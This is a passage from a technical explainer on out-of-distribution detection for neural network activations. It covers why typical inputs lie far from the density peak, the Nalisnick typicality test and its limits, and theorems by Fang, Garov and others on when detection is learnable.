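Each aᵢ² averages 1, so the sum averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. The surprisal of ID inputs therefore averages about 1,419 nats, with a standard deviation of 22. The vector with the highest probability density has every neuron exactly at its mean. Its surprisal is 919 nats, more than 22 standard deviations below the average.

The density at the centre is about 10²¹⁷ times the density at a typical ID input, but ID inputs almost never occur near the centre because the region around it has so little volume. The volume of a thin shell at distance r from the centre grows in proportion to r⁹⁹⁹, while the density falls as exp(−r²/2). Their product peaks at r ≈ 31.6, so nearly all ID inputs lie in a thin shell around that distance. The chance that an ID input lies within 20 of the centre is less than one in 10⁶⁸.

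The table compares two detectors, each set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. One rejects only high-surprisal inputs, and the other also rejects inputs with extremely low surprisal.

| Activation vector | Surprisal (nats) | Rejects only high surprisal | Rejects both extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every neuron at its mean | 919 | accepts | rejects |
| A typical vector, all activations 10% weaker | 1,324 | accepts | rejects |
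| A typical vector | 1,419 | accepts | accepts |
| A typical vector, all activations 10% stronger | 1,524 | rejects | rejects |
| One neuron at 31.6, the rest at their means | 1,419 | accepts | accepts |

The weaker activations matter most in practice, because OOD images may well activate a network less strongly than ID images. If every OOD input resembled the second row, a score that took high surprisal as a sign that an input is OOD would have an AUROC of about 0.05%. It would rank almost every OOD input as more in-distribution than almost every ID input.

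#### Testing for typicality

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, developed a test that rejects inputs whose density is either unusually high or unusually low. They wanted to explain a failure of generative models that learn a density for images themselves. Glow, one such model, gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10, the data it was trained on, yet it never generated an image resembling a house number. They proposed that house numbers lie in a region of high density that contains very little of the total probability, like the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian.

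Their test takes a batch of M inputs and computes

|(1/M) Σ h(xₘ) − H|,

where H is the average surprisal of the training data. If the difference is larger than a threshold, the test flags the whole batch. To set the threshold, they repeatedly draw batches from held-out ID data and find the value that 99% of them stay below.

With the CIFAR-10 model, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, while flagging about 1% of ID batches. Averaging helps because it reduces random variation in surprisal. The test can also run on a single image, but the results for pairs suggest that it would miss many individual OOD images.

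Some OOD sets had nearly the same range of surprisal as the ID data. The test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, and it couldn't reliably distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from the faces on which another Glow model was trained. The last row of the table shows the same weakness. A vector with one neuron 31.6 standard deviations from its mean is plainly abnormal, but its total surprisal is exactly average. Checking the largest surprisal of any single neuron would catch it.

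Typicality also depends on coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh point out that if we transform the data so that their density is uniform, every input has the same surprisal and is therefore typical. They also note that other researchers attribute the failures to errors in the learned densities, so typicality may not fully explain the high density of house numbers. Even so, the Gaussian calculation shows that an activation detector should check for unusually low surprisal as well as unusually high surprisal.

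### No detector works against every possible OOD distribution

A post-hoc detector usually learns only from ID data but must recognise inputs from unspecified distributions. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when this is possible. They consider a set of possible pairs of one ID and one OOD distribution. OOD detection is learnable for that set if a single algorithm, trained only on ID examples, has an error that converges to the lowest achievable on every pair as the number of examples grows. The error includes both wrong labels on ID inputs and failures to tell ID from OOD.

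If the set includes every possible pair of ID and OOD distributions, detection is not learnable, provided the available detectors offer more than one way of dividing inputs into ID and OOD. Overlap between the two distributions can also make detection unlearnable. Suppose ID and OOD inputs look exactly alike. If 10% of inputs are OOD, accepting everything gives the lowest error, but if 90% are OOD, rejecting everything does. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can make the right choice in both.

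Ruling out overlap isn't sufficient. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable across all non-overlapping pairs if three conditions hold:

- For every input, at least one of the available detectors would reject it.
- The detectors have a finite VC dimension, which means there is a limit to how many inputs they can divide up in every possible way.
- There is no limit to how many different inputs a detector can accept as ID.

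Detectors based on ordinary neural networks generally meet these conditions when the number of possible inputs is infinite. For fully connected networks, and for detectors that use softmax or energy scores, Fang and colleagues show that a suitable architecture can make detection learnable across all non-overlapping pairs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images of a given size is finite, but even for small colour photographs it is too large for anyone to sample them all. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) extends the theory to commonly used metrics and again finds several cases where detection cannot be learned.

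Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that the result for non-overlapping distributions holds even if detectors are unrestricted and the number of examples needed can vary from one pair of distributions to another. For example, suppose ID activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 but never equal exactly 0.3172, and every OOD activation is 0.3172. The two distributions don't overlap, but no finite sample of ID activations would reveal the gap. Across all non-overlapping pairs, no algorithm can guarantee an error below α(1 − α), where α is the share of OOD inputs. If a tenth of the inputs are OOD, this bound is 9%, only slightly better than the 10% error from accepting every input.

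#### What remains possible

The OOD inputs in this example all fall on one exact value, which is not very realistic and suggests which assumptions would help. Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection becomes learnable if the distributions don't overlap and there is a known limit on how abruptly the densities of either the ID or the OOD distributions can change. This result could cover some near-OOD cases.

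OOD detection is also learnable if every OOD input is more than a known distance τ from every possible ID input. The algorithm accepts a new input if it lies within τ of any training example. It never accepts an OOD input, and with enough examples it rejects very few ID inputs. This rule is similar to the nearest-neighbour detector, and Fang and colleagues show that such a detector succeeds under similar assumptions when the input space is also closed and bounded.

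The guarantee applies to a score based on activations only if the gap exists between the activations, not just between the inputs. The green shoe and the green digit are far apart as images but may have identical activations. A network can also give two similar images activations that are far apart.

Limiting the possible distributions can also make detection learnable. Fang and colleagues prove that, when there are only finitely many possible ID distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when each ID distribution has a detector that is nearly optimal for it and for all the OOD distributions that might accompany it. An operator usually has one ID dataset, so they mainly have to decide which OOD inputs to plan for. The theorems show that success depends on assumptions about those inputs, and ID data can't verify those assumptions. The theorems don't show that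 detectors must fail on the OOD inputs they actually receive.

#### Choosing features for a specified OOD distribution

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make those assumptions the starting point, extending work they first presented in 2025. They specify distributions for a network's activations Z on ID and OOD inputs, then look for a transformed feature Z̃ that separates the two. Their method minimises

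−D + α [I(Z;Z̃) − β I(Z̃;Y)].

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ID and OOD distributions of Z̃, summed over both directions. Y records whether an input is ID or OOD, and α and β set the weights. The formula rewards features that differ between ID and OOD inputs, while the term I(Z;Z̃) penalises irrelevant detail in them. The mutual information with Y has a clear meaning here because the user has specified both distributions.

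Different assumptions about OOD data lead to different detectors. Mondal and colleagues found that capping large activations, as ReAct does, corresponds to a stronger penalty on irrelevant detail, which they associate with noisier OOD data. Removing small activations, as ASH does, suits OOD distributions with heavier tails. This may help explain why the ranking of detectors changes from one dataset to another.

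They also used the framework to design a new method for reshaping activations that ranked in the top three of 21 methods on every combination of dataset and network they tested. But to make the calculation manageable, they assume that neurons are independent within ID data and within OOD data. The resulting features can respond to unusual values of individual neurons, but the derivation leaves out the unusual combinations of values that PMI would measure.
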